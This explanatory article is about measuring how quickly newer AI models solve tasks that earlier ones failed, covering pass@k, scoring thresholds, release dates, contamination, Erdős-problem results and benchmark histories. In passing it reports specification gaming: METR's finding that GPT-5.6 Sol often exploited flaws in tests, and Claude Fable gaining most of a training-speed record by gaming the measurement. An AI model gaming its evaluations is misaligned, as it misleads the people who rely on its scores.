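# How long AI models take to solve the tasks that earlier models failed

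## What is being timed, and when the clock starts and stops

AI models can often solve tasks that the best model failed a few months earlier. Researchers, forecasters and journalists treat the length of that wait as a sign of how fast AI is progressing. The measured length depends on how often somebody tried the task, what they accepted as a solution, and which dates they assigned to the models.

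In mid-2026, Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, asked two OpenAI models to settle a conjecture about the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Statisticians who test thousands of hypotheses at once, for instance when they scan the human genome for variants linked to a disease, use the procedure to limit the share of false alarms among their findings. For some twenty years most specialists had believed, without a proof, that the limit also holds for a common kind of correlated data. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*, GPT-5.5 found no answer in roughly 20 hours of work with several agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol Pro disproved the conjecture in about an hour and a half. It had received only the definition of the procedure and a direct request to prove or disprove the conjecture. *The Benjamini–Hochberg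 Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample in which the procedure is set to a false discovery rate of 1% but the actual rate exceeds 1.04%.

OpenAI's launch announcements for the two models, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) and *GPT‑5.6* (2026), are dated 23 April and 9 July, 77 days apart. Whether the problem also took 77 days to solve depends on how that time is defined.

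A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, as GPT-5.5 was in the spring of 2026. A *successor model* is any later model, from any developer, tested on a task that an earlier model attempted. The task may stand alone, like Dobriban's conjecture, or belong to a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

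Three intervals can follow a failure. The *failure-to-solve lag* runs from a documented failure by the best model of the day to the first success by any model. The *reliability lag* runs from that first success to a model that succeeds on most attempts. A single successful run, such as the one Dobriban's paper describes, doesn't show how often further runs would succeed. The *catch-up lag* runs from when one model reaches a level of performance to when a rival, smaller or open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) reaches it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the catch-up lag of the best open-weight models has averaged four months since January 2026, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks.

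A claim like "AI could not do this in spring and can do it by autumn" may mean that one expensive model got one run right, that a model which used to succeed occasionally now succeeds reliably, or that a free model now does what only one company's product could do before. The time it takes to reach one of these points can shrink without the others shrinking.

### One attempt or many

Language models produce their answers with an element of chance, so the same model may fail a task and then solve it on a second try. "Can it do this?" therefore has a probability for an answer. Write *p* for the chance that a single attempt succeeds; evaluators call this pass@1. If attempts are independent, each one fails with probability 1 − *p*, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is

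pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) applied this measure to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. For three problems shown in the paper, the chance of success per attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A tester who gives Codex one attempt at the hardest of these three will almost certainly record a failure, but by the formula, a tester who gives it a hundred attempts has a 39% chance of recording a success.

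The formula applies to one problem at a time. For a whole benchmark, *Efficient Prediction of Pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) defines pass@*k* as the average of the problems' separate values. Applying the formula to the average success rate instead can give a much higher figure. With Codex's overall 28.8% and *k* = 100, it gives practically 100%, but Codex reached 70.2%, because the hard problems have success rates well below the average and extra attempts help much less on them.

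Putting an observed success rate straight into the formula gives a biased estimate. For example, twenty attempts at the 0.005 problem will all fail about nine times in ten, and the formula then gives zero for every *k*. Chen and colleagues instead drew 200 samples per problem and calculated the share of all possible sets of *k* samples that contained at least one correct program.

In an invented example of how this affects a lag, three successive models appear six months apart, and their chances of solving a certain task on one attempt are 5%, 50% and 90%.

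| Model | Release | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | month 0 | 5% | 19% | 81% |
| B | month 6 | 50% | 94% | almost 100% |
| C | month 12 | 90% | 99.99% | almost 100% |

If "solved" means at least a 50% chance of success on a single attempt, B is the first model to solve the task, six months after A. If it means at least an 80% chance on a single attempt, C is the first, twelve months after A. If it means at least an 80% chance of one success in 32 attempts, A already solves the task, so there is no earlier failure to measure from. If it means at least a 99% chance on a single attempt, no model has solved the task yet.

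Allowing more attempts also shifts time from the failure-to-solve lag to the reliability lag. Suppose reliability means success on more than half of single attempts, which only C achieves. If the first recorded success is B's, each lag is six months. With 32 attempts, the first success is probably A's, and all twelve months count as reliability lag.

The recorded lag also depends on luck. With one attempt per model, the first recorded success comes from A in 5% of cases, from B in about 48% and from C in about 43%. In the remaining 5%, all three fail. The recorded lag for the same three models can therefore be zero, six months or a year.

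One success in 32 attempts is most useful when someone can easily identify it. A further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. The figure fell to 44.5% when Chen and colleagues chose a single program without running the tests, taking the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. Pass@*k* therefore comes close to measuring useful ability for programs with tests or proofs with a mechanical checker, but is much further from it for a legal memorandum.

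### What counts as solved

Thresholds become looser still when people judge results by eye. In June 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet a reader that by June 2025 image generators would follow prompts that specify how several objects relate to each other, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. The bet effectively used a pass@10 rule, since Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of ten images was correct in every detail.

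Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes what followed. Alexander claimed victory after three months, based on images from Google's Imagen, but outside evaluators accepted only one of the five prompts. In January 2024 they accepted two for OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In December 2024 Alexander gave Imagen 3 three out of five, enough to win, and another grader, in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, gave it four. The agreed judge settled the bet in June 2025, when OpenAI's 4o got all five right. Even that is only the date of the test, and 4o may have been able to do this earlier. *Adventures in pixel space*, a blog post from 30 March 2025, already credits it with composing one of Alexander's scenes correctly.

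So people have defended three months, thirty months and three years as the lag for the same small task. The psychologist Gary Marcus would presumably accept none of them for the ability as a whole. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he grants the terms of the bet but disputes that passing five prompts amounts to mastering composition. Alexander also reports that 4o got a more crowded prompt wrong.

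Even with automatic scoring, the result can depend on what counts as a success. The evaluation group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often exploited flaws in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates robust.

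A recorded failure may also reflect the test set-up more than the model. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, public models scored below 40% in the tests of *MathArena* (2025). *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) cites 31.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 21.4% for xAI's Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5. It reports that each model solved five of the six problems when run in a harness (the software around a model) that made it check and revise its own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 were on the market before the contest, so they had not trained on its questions. Because the models stayed the same, a lag counted from the first, poor result would have measured progress in elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and computing power that testers use to get a model's best performance.

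### Which dates to use

Outsiders can test a model only once it is available. According to release dates from Epoch AI and OpenAI, the gaps between the releases of GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 were 28 to 98 days long. If one model fails a task and the next succeeds, the ability arrived at some point between the two releases, so an observer knows the lag only to within that gap. Testing models from several developers can narrow the gap, since a rival may release a model in the middle of it.

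The starting date is just as uncertain, because it depends on when someone first tries the task. A tester who tries a task on the day GPT-5.5 is released, and again on the day GPT-5.6 is released, records a lag of 77 days, while one who first tries it the day before GPT-5.6's release records a lag of one day. Dobriban could have made the failed attempt at any time after 23 April, and dated the paper 15 July, so the lag in that case is anywhere between a day or so and 83 days. Very short lags are especially suspect because they often result from somebody thinking of the task late.

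Models also have their abilities before they are released. METR published its evaluation of the finished GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 13 days before general release, and OpenAI's staff had used the model internally before that. The gap was much longer for OpenAI's o3, which Epoch AI lists with a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. Any lag that ends with o3 can therefore differ by almost four months depending on which date is used.

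Unreleased models may be further ahead than public results suggest. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that commentators took the public models' middling olympiad scores as a sign of weakness one day before the news that unreleased models had reached the gold-medal standard. Anyone who started the clock when the public models failed would have been timing a task that a laboratory had already solved.

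The delay between a model being ready and becoming public causes errors when it varies from model to model. A constant delay would matter little, because if every model became public exactly two months after it was ready, the time between two public dates would equal the time between the two internal ones. Mixing the two kinds of date also causes errors, for example when counting from a public model's failure to a laboratory's announcement of a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use.

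### Tasks that nobody has solved yet

A task that no model has yet solved has a start date but no end date. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that observation ends before the event happens (*Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis*, 2026). This is common in medical studies, where some patients are still alive when the study ends. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) warns that discarding such patients introduces significant bias.

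With AI tasks, the bias makes progress look faster than it was. Suppose the best models failed ten tasks in the same month. Two years later, newer models have solved six of them, after 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 months, and four remain unsolved. The six solved tasks took six months on average. Counting the other four at 24 months each, the least they could take, raises the average to 13.2 months, and the true average is higher still. The median is safer here. It is 10.5 months, halfway between the fifth and sixth solution times, however long the other four tasks take.

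Leaving out unsolved tasks can make progress appear to speed up. A task that models first failed three years ago can have a lag of up to 36 months, but one they first failed three months ago can have a lag of three months at most. Among solved tasks, the lags therefore get shorter as the starting dates get more recent, even if models are improving no faster than before.

*How far behind are open models* measures how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. It sets score thresholds on 17 benchmarks, starts a clock when a closed model first crosses one, and stops it when an open model does. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 passed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. The paper dates this gap to January 2025, when it closed, so that gaps still open today do not distort the comparison with earlier years.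 This method leaves out any gap that no open model ever closes. The paper also notes that the first model to cross a threshold tends to have had a lucky run, which favours closed models where a benchmark tests more of them.

If errors in a benchmark put the target score out of reach, the clock never stops. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, contain errors (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*), so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating, and a clock set to stop at 95% would run forever. Leading models have clustered just below that ceiling since 2024, a state known as saturation.

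## Giving the same task to older and newer models

Most lags between a failure and a later success are calculated from unplanned records. For example, one person reports a failure in spring, and another, using different prompts, tools and standards, reports a success in autumn. A re-run avoids these differences because a single tester gives the same task to a series of models from different dates and grades them all in the same way. The results can still mislead. An older model may fail a task it could have solved with a better setup, and a newer one may succeed because it had already seen the answer or found a way to pass the grading without solving the task.

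### Twelve models and one experiment

In August 2026 a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to write code that reproduces an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper proposes supervising capable AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides before a judge, and tests the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge is a small neural network that learns to recognise a digit from only six of the image's pixels. Two debaters take turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The debaters choose their pixels without a neural network, using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game and favours the moves that tend to win.

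A correct reproduction needs a working judge and a working game. The researcher listed 14 requirements, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many each attempt met.

| Model | What its attempts achieved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Started on the digit classifier, then quickly got lost |
| GPT-3.5 | Defined a classifier correctly, but failed to train it on a few pixels, let the debaters play at random, or made other conceptual mistakes |
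| GPT-4 | Got neither the judge nor the game right |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Left empty placeholders where the hardest parts should have been |
| GPT-4o | Left placeholders again, or got the tree search wrong |
| o1 | Built a genuine search tree and debate protocol on the third attempt; the other two had flaws |
| GPT-4.1, o3 | Wrote code that looks mostly correct but contains subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Substantially reproduced the experiment in most attempts, and GPT-5.6 did so in all three |

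One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign. On the lying debater's turns, the program should count a position that is good for the truthful side as bad. Without the sign, both debaters work towards the same result. The code still runs, so a hurried user could easily miss the error.

The number of requirements met rises from GPT-3.5 onward, showing about three years of progress before the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. Under a pass/fail rule, the ability seems to arrive all at once with GPT-5, because almost every earlier attempt fails. GPT-5.6, released eleven months after GPT-5, was the model that got the experiment right in all three attempts.

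There was a similar dispute earlier about model size. In 2022 several researchers described "emergent" abilities, which small models appear to lack entirely and larger ones suddenly have. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that these jumps often result from the scoring rule. When they gave GPT-3 family models arithmetic problems and counted only fully correct answers, accuracy stayed flat and then rose sharply at a certain size, but when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, performance improved smoothly with size.

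An invented version of the debate task shows why. Suppose a model meets each of the 14 requirements with probability *q*, independently of the others. It then meets 14*q* requirements on average, but the probability that it meets all 14 is *q*^14.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
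| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 98% | 13.7 | 75% |

The pass rate barely changes with the first four extra requirements, then goes to almost half with the next two. Anyone who sees only the last column will conclude that nothing changed for a long time.

The scoring rule explains some jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, falls below a threshold. This held under continuous scoring too. The jump also matters in its own right, since a debate experiment with one wrong sign is useless even if it meets 13 of 14 requirements. And a smooth curve drawn afterwards isn't a forecast. The list of requirements dates from 2026, when models could already pass, so it couldn't have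 provided a warning in 2023.

The task would also have been hard to use then, because the earliest attempts were so far from correct that a grader would have seen little difference in quality between them. The researcher suspects that people today dismiss other tasks as impossible to grade for the same reason.

It is unclear how far the result extends beyond this task. One person chose the experiment, wrote the requirements and did the grading, and all 12 models come from one company. Each model had only three attempts, and a model with a true success rate of just 37% would succeed in all three about one time in twenty. The debate paper has also been public since 2018, so the newer models may have trained on more discussion of it, or more code based on it, than the older ones.

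### When the older model could have done it

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *But Dumbo could already fly?* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that if a company presents a result as evidence that its new model is more capable, somebody needs to show that earlier models could not have produced it. Otherwise the result may be due to a long search through many problems, a problem that happened to be easy, or better elicitation.

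Hoel's example is a problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946: given *n* points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős showed that a suitably scaled square grid gives a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, so that the maximum is *n*^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI said that the model was general-purpose and that the company had been trying it on a collection of Erdős problems.

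Soon afterwards Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, obtained the disproof from GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already available to the public. GPT-5.5 had come out 27 days before OpenAI's announcement. Nobody had published a failed attempt with it, so the time from failure to success can't be measured in this case.

Ma did give the model some help. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* calls it "a small hint". Hoel, who read the transcript, reports that Ma in effect told the model that a disproof was already known, asked it for a few profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. Hoel therefore suggests that the new model's achievement may have been little more than solving the problem without the hint.

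In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers suggests a way to think about how much a hint helps. He would measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest series of hints that lets an expert reconstruct it. If the hints contain *k* bits of information and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is something like 2^*k* + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try all 2^*k* possibilities.

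The first hint on Gowers's list for this problem is to look for a counterexample. Formally, this hint counts as one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers thinks it should count for more, because most mathematicians believed the conjecture and Gowers had never thought of trying to disprove it. For instance, if experts had put the chance of a counterexample at 5%, learning that one exists would provide log₂(1/0.05), or about 4.3 bits.

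A user can replace the hint fairly cheaply by setting one copy of the model to prove the conjecture and another to disprove it. Hoel similarly says that a program could replace the rest of Ma's help by asking the model for several ideas and having it pursue each in turn. Five ideas in each direction would mean ten searches instead of one. This would cost more but need no insight from the user, at least where someone can check the resulting proofs.

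Whether a prompt presents a problem as solvable also affects how much effort a model puts in. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who left university without a degree, began giving Erdős problems to AI models in December 2025. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier. OpenAI's own researchers appear to have had the same difficulty. After the company published the prompt behind its proof of another old conjecture, a mathematician said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the necessary effort. The prompt also had the model divide the work among as many as 64 agents.

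If the hint works mainly as encouragement, a false one should work too. A tester could tell every model, old and new, that every problem on a list has been solved, whether or not it has. All the models would then get the same encouragement, and any remaining difference in results would come from the models themselves. Models can solve some problems without encouragement. Price solved another Erdős problem by giving GPT-5.4 Pro only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

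In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute measured a related kind of help. They let six models submit answers to the same question repeatedly, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it, so a tester who knows the answer can evidently help a model a great deal on some tasks. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, resubmission added 7.5 points with feedback and 5.3 without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but the sample had only 12 problems and could have missed a moderate effect.

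Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied to the news about GPT-5.5 that the new model matters because it makes such discoveries easier. That is a claim about success rates, which a single transcript can't settle. According to Understanding AI, an OpenAI chart shows the internal model solving this problem about half the time with the largest budget. Ma's success shows that GPT-5.5 Pro's success rate with a hint is above zero, but it could be 50% or 1%. Hoel's objection therefore refutes the claim that only the new model could find the disproof, but leaves open whether the new model finds it much more often. As Hoel says, some older version surely could never have found it, but nobody knows which.

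The timing also depended a lot on whether anyone gave the problem serious attention. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős problems, says a human discoverer would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, be willing to doubt Erdős, believe that the grid construction could extend to other number systems, and know the relevant number theory well. Few people meet all four conditions. AI models had the knowledge, but somebody still had to give one the problem. Daniel Litt, another mathematician who commented on the disproof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics so far has come from trawling through whole lists of problems. If so, the date of a solution partly depends on when a company tried the list.

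### A problem that older models could already solve

Researchers went back and tested other models on one unsolved problem about hypergraphs, which are networks in which a single link can join any number of points. The mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had a method for building large hypergraphs that avoid a certain pattern. In 2019 they conjectured that a better construction exists, but could not find it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Barreto and Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro.

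Epoch AI had included the problem in FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of unsolved research questions. After the problem was solved, Epoch AI finished a general harness for the benchmark and used it to give other models four attempts each. According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the standard GPT-5.4 solved it twice each. The older GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking failed all four attempts.

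Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, a month before GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 gets the credit but was not the first model that could do the task. If the failures of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, are genuine, models gained the ability within about two months. Testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro might have narrowed this period further, but Epoch AI could no longer run it because Google had retired it.

GPT-5.4 Pro may have been recorded as failing a problem that it could solve. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved none of the Open Problems when Epoch AI tested it before its release. If the test included the hypergraph problem, GPT-5.4 Pro failed that problem and then became the first to solve it when different people prompted it.

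Four attempts are also too few to show that a model can't do something. Opus 4.6 appeared to have a 25% chance of success per attempt, and a model with that chance would fail four times in a row 32% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, four failures rule out only success rates above about 53%. The three older models' combined results are stronger evidence, because if each model had a 25% chance, all 12 attempts would fail only 3% of the time. At least one of them probably had a lower chance than that, but these results don't show which one.

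The comparison also uses a narrower test than the one the original solution passed. In the harness, models have to write a program that produces better hypergraphs, and Epoch AI did not check whether the other models could also prove the general result. GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a proof, and *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean* now contains a version of its bound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because it decided the question was not notable enough, regardless of the merits of the AI's solution.

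### When the newer model hasn't really done it

Other errors make progress look faster than it is, and the best known is contamination. After a tester publishes a question that models get wrong, the question and its answer can enter the next model's training data. That model may then recall the answer without being any better at the task.

In a familiar example from 2024, many people shared the discovery that leading chatbots could not say how many times the letter *r* occurs in "strawberry". Spelling is awkward for language models because they process text in chunks that are often several letters long. A later model that answers "three" may have learned to count letters, but it may also have learned this one answer from the many web pages about the failure, or its developer may have trained it on such questions in response. Repeating the original question can't distinguish these explanations.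 Testing a few hundred unfamiliar words would be better, since a model that had memorised a single answer would fail. A model with special training in letter-counting would pass because it really could count letters, but this would be little evidence of progress in general.

This problem gets worse as a failure gets more publicity, so famous failures are a poor basis for estimating lags, even though their starting dates are the best documented.

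In mathematics, a model that appears to solve an open problem may have found an answer published decades earlier. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced that AI had solved Erdős Problem 333. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's website pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Quanta Magazine reports that a team led by Google DeepMind used Gemini to go through 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The team found new solutions to four and forgotten solutions to nine more.

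A benchmark question meant to require days of original work becomes a different task if a paper contains the main step, though retrieval is also useful and can be difficult. When GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve one FrontierMath problem, it apparently used a shortcut from a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about. Keeping solutions from developers guards against more direct leakage, and GPT-5.4 Pro's results showed no statistically significant difference between held-out FrontierMath problems and the rest.

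Newer models can also exploit the scoring. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to shorten the time needed to train an image classifier to more than 94% accuracy. Anthropic's Claude Fable beat the existing record by 22.0% according to the automatic measurement, but about two thirds of that gain came from changes that merely gamed the measurement. Without them, its best run gained 7.6%, which still made it the only one of the three to set a genuine new record. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recorded gains of 22.9% and 23.4%, but against a different, earlier record, so the three percentages cannot be compared directly.

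### Problems that nobody has solved

Using a problem with no known solution avoids several of these errors, because no model can have memorised the answer and no tester can reveal it by accident. In mathematics, a computer can also check the proof, so the result does not depend on a person's judgement.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a benchmark built on this idea. At Epoch AI's request, Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were unsolved in August 2026 and Bloom considered important and difficult. They make up about a tenth of the unsolved problems on the website. Bloom estimated that AI had solved only three to five problems of this standard by then. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, without internet access but with an offline collection of papers. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

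Epoch AI ran five models under these rules. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Hoel's main worry about hints and hindsight does not apply, because every model was given the same problems when nobody knew the answers.

Further attempts suggest that Astra's two-problem lead was not luck. Across all runs, Astra solved one of the two problems in six out of six attempts and the other in four out of four. The four older models had only one attempt at each problem. A model with a fairly high success rate could fail once, but it would be odd for all four to fail both problems if they were close to Astra's level.

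The further attempts also solved three more problems. Astra solved one in two of four attempts, and each of the other two in one of three attempts. Its total of five solved problems can't be fairly compared with the older models' zero, because Epoch AI gave only Astra the extra attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. These cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI keeps the official score at two because each successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300 and would have counted as a failure under the benchmark's own limit.

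Requiring proofs in Lean can cause false failures of another kind. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture ran to 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the standard library lacked a deep result that the prose proof could cite. A model might find such an argument and still score zero. The zeros for GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries therefore show that these models could not both find and formalise a solution for $300, but they might still have been able to find one.

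False successes are unlikely but possible. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already translated 50 of the problems into Lean, and Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18. If any of these translations is wrong, a model could prove an easier statement than the one Erdős had in mind.

The test stays usable indefinitely for models whose training data end before August 2026, as long as they have no internet access and somebody can still run them. For later models, the number of usable problems falls as more are solved. Epoch AI intends to leave out any problem that somebody solved before a model's training data end, and to compare all models on the remaining problems. Astra's five solutions became public on 1 September, so a model with training data from after that date has at most 63 problems left whose solutions it can't have seen in training.

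This filter first removes the problems that AI could solve, so the remaining ones get harder on average, and scores on them will understate progress. It also removes the before-and-after evidence. If a model from 2027 solves a problem that Astra solved in 2026, it may be reproducing a solution from its training data. A failure is still informative, because a model that can't solve what an earlier one solved is presumably weaker at such work, even with the solution in its training data.

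Nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it, and no filter can fix that. If every model scores zero, the models may be nearly good enough, or the conjecture may remain unsolved for another century. The 14 requirements of the debate experiment could show how close each attempt came because someone already knew what a correct one looked like.

### What a fair comparison holds constant

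The tester should set the task, the scoring rule and the threshold for success before seeing any results. The plan should also include partial credit, because a pass/fail score can hide progress. Each model should then get the same prompt, tools and hints, including any statement that a solution exists.

McFadyen and colleagues come close to this standard. They gave three successive generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI the same harness, prompts and budgets, with five attempts per task in each condition. They counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeded in at least two attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 2% chance of succeeding at least twice. The stricter rule will sometimes miss a real but rare ability, so a study of first solves might report results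 under both rules.

Testing every model in the same harness is not necessarily fair, because the harness may suit one model better than another. McFadyen and colleagues caution that a shared set-up does not guarantee that each model performs at its best. When an older model fails, a sensible tester will therefore try again to get it to succeed, using whatever prompt or harness works. Success then disproves the claim that the older model lacked the ability, while failure after real effort is much better evidence for that claim than failure on the first try.

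Budgets are harder to equalise, because newer models make better use of large ones. On FrontierMath, increasing the budget from one million to ten million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving, so a comparison at one million tokens would understate the newer models' lead. On the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, however, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. METR (2026), which usually reports scores at one fixed level of spending, acknowledges that this works well only if scores level off early. It is safer to test all models over the same wide range of budgets and publish the full curve of scores against budget. Readers can then see how the lag depends on budget, for example when a task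 became possible for $1,000 some time before it became possible for $10.

The series should also include the models in between, to narrow down when an ability first appeared. Developers retire old models, as Epoch AI found with Gemini 3 Pro, so anyone who expects to need a comparison later should run today's models now on problems they fail and keep the transcripts.

A person needs to read those transcripts, because a score alone does not show whether a model took a shortcut by using an old preprint or wrote a program that tampers with the clock. Outsiders often don't have the transcripts for the most striking results. The mathematicians who checked OpenAI's disproof saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. They could confirm that the proof was correct, but to judge how much better the new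 model was than the old one, they would also have needed to know how many problems OpenAI tried, how many attempts each one got, and how GPT-5.5 did on the same problems.

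## How fast particular benchmarks were solved

Benchmarks provide the longest records of older and newer models attempting the same tasks. Prompts, tools and budgets change over the years, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they show roughly when the best models went from failing most of a test to passing most of it.

The table covers eight well-known benchmarks, uses a threshold of 80%, and counts only released models. If no launch score is available, the early score comes from the months after launch.

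| Benchmark | Came out | Best early score | First model at 80% or more | Months between | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | about 20% (2020) | by Dec 2025 | at most 73 | 98.5% (Nov 2026) |
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | 43.9% | Mar 2023 | 30 | 91.8% (Dec 2024) |
| GSM8K | Oct 2021 | 55% | by Mar 2023 | at most 17 | 92% (Mar 2023) |
| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | 42% | Feb or Mar 2025 | 15–16 | 96.0% (Sep 2026) |
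| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 49.0% (Oct 2024) | Nov 2025 to Apr 2026 | 15–20 | 97.0% (Jul 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | below 10% | not by Sep 2026 | more than 19 | 65.0% (Sep 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | 3.0% (May 2025) | by Mar 2026 | at most 12 | 95.8% (Nov 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | 0.50% | Sep 2026, in one of two harnesses | 5 | 100% (Nov 2026) |

The waits get shorter towards the bottom of the table, but the rows aren't independent. GPT-4 passed 80% on both MMLU and GSM8K in March 2023, so the 13-month difference between their waits comes entirely from their release dates. Models passed 80% on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 within a few months of each other, although the tests came out more than five years apart. A general advance in AI can let models solve several benchmarks at once, and the newest of them then has the shortest wait. It takes a much larger sample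 to tell whether models are solving benchmarks faster in general.

The threshold matters too. At 70% instead of 80%, the wait for SWE-bench Verified would be at most nine months.

### School maths, exams and bug reports

OpenAI published GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, in 2021. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them, but they were hard for the models of the time because each takes several steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. Mint, an Indian newspaper, reports that on a test of such problems, children aged nine to 12 scored 60% and OpenAI's system scored 55%. GPT-4 scored 92% about 17 months later.

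MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. It was supposed to stay difficult because nobody is an expert in all 57. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 43.9% (GPT-3, 2020) to 86.4% (GPT-4, March 2023) and then 91.8% (o1, December 2024). Human experts, each working in their own field, would score an estimated 89.8%. The score in the table is two years old because some trackers now mark MMLU as saturated and leave it out.

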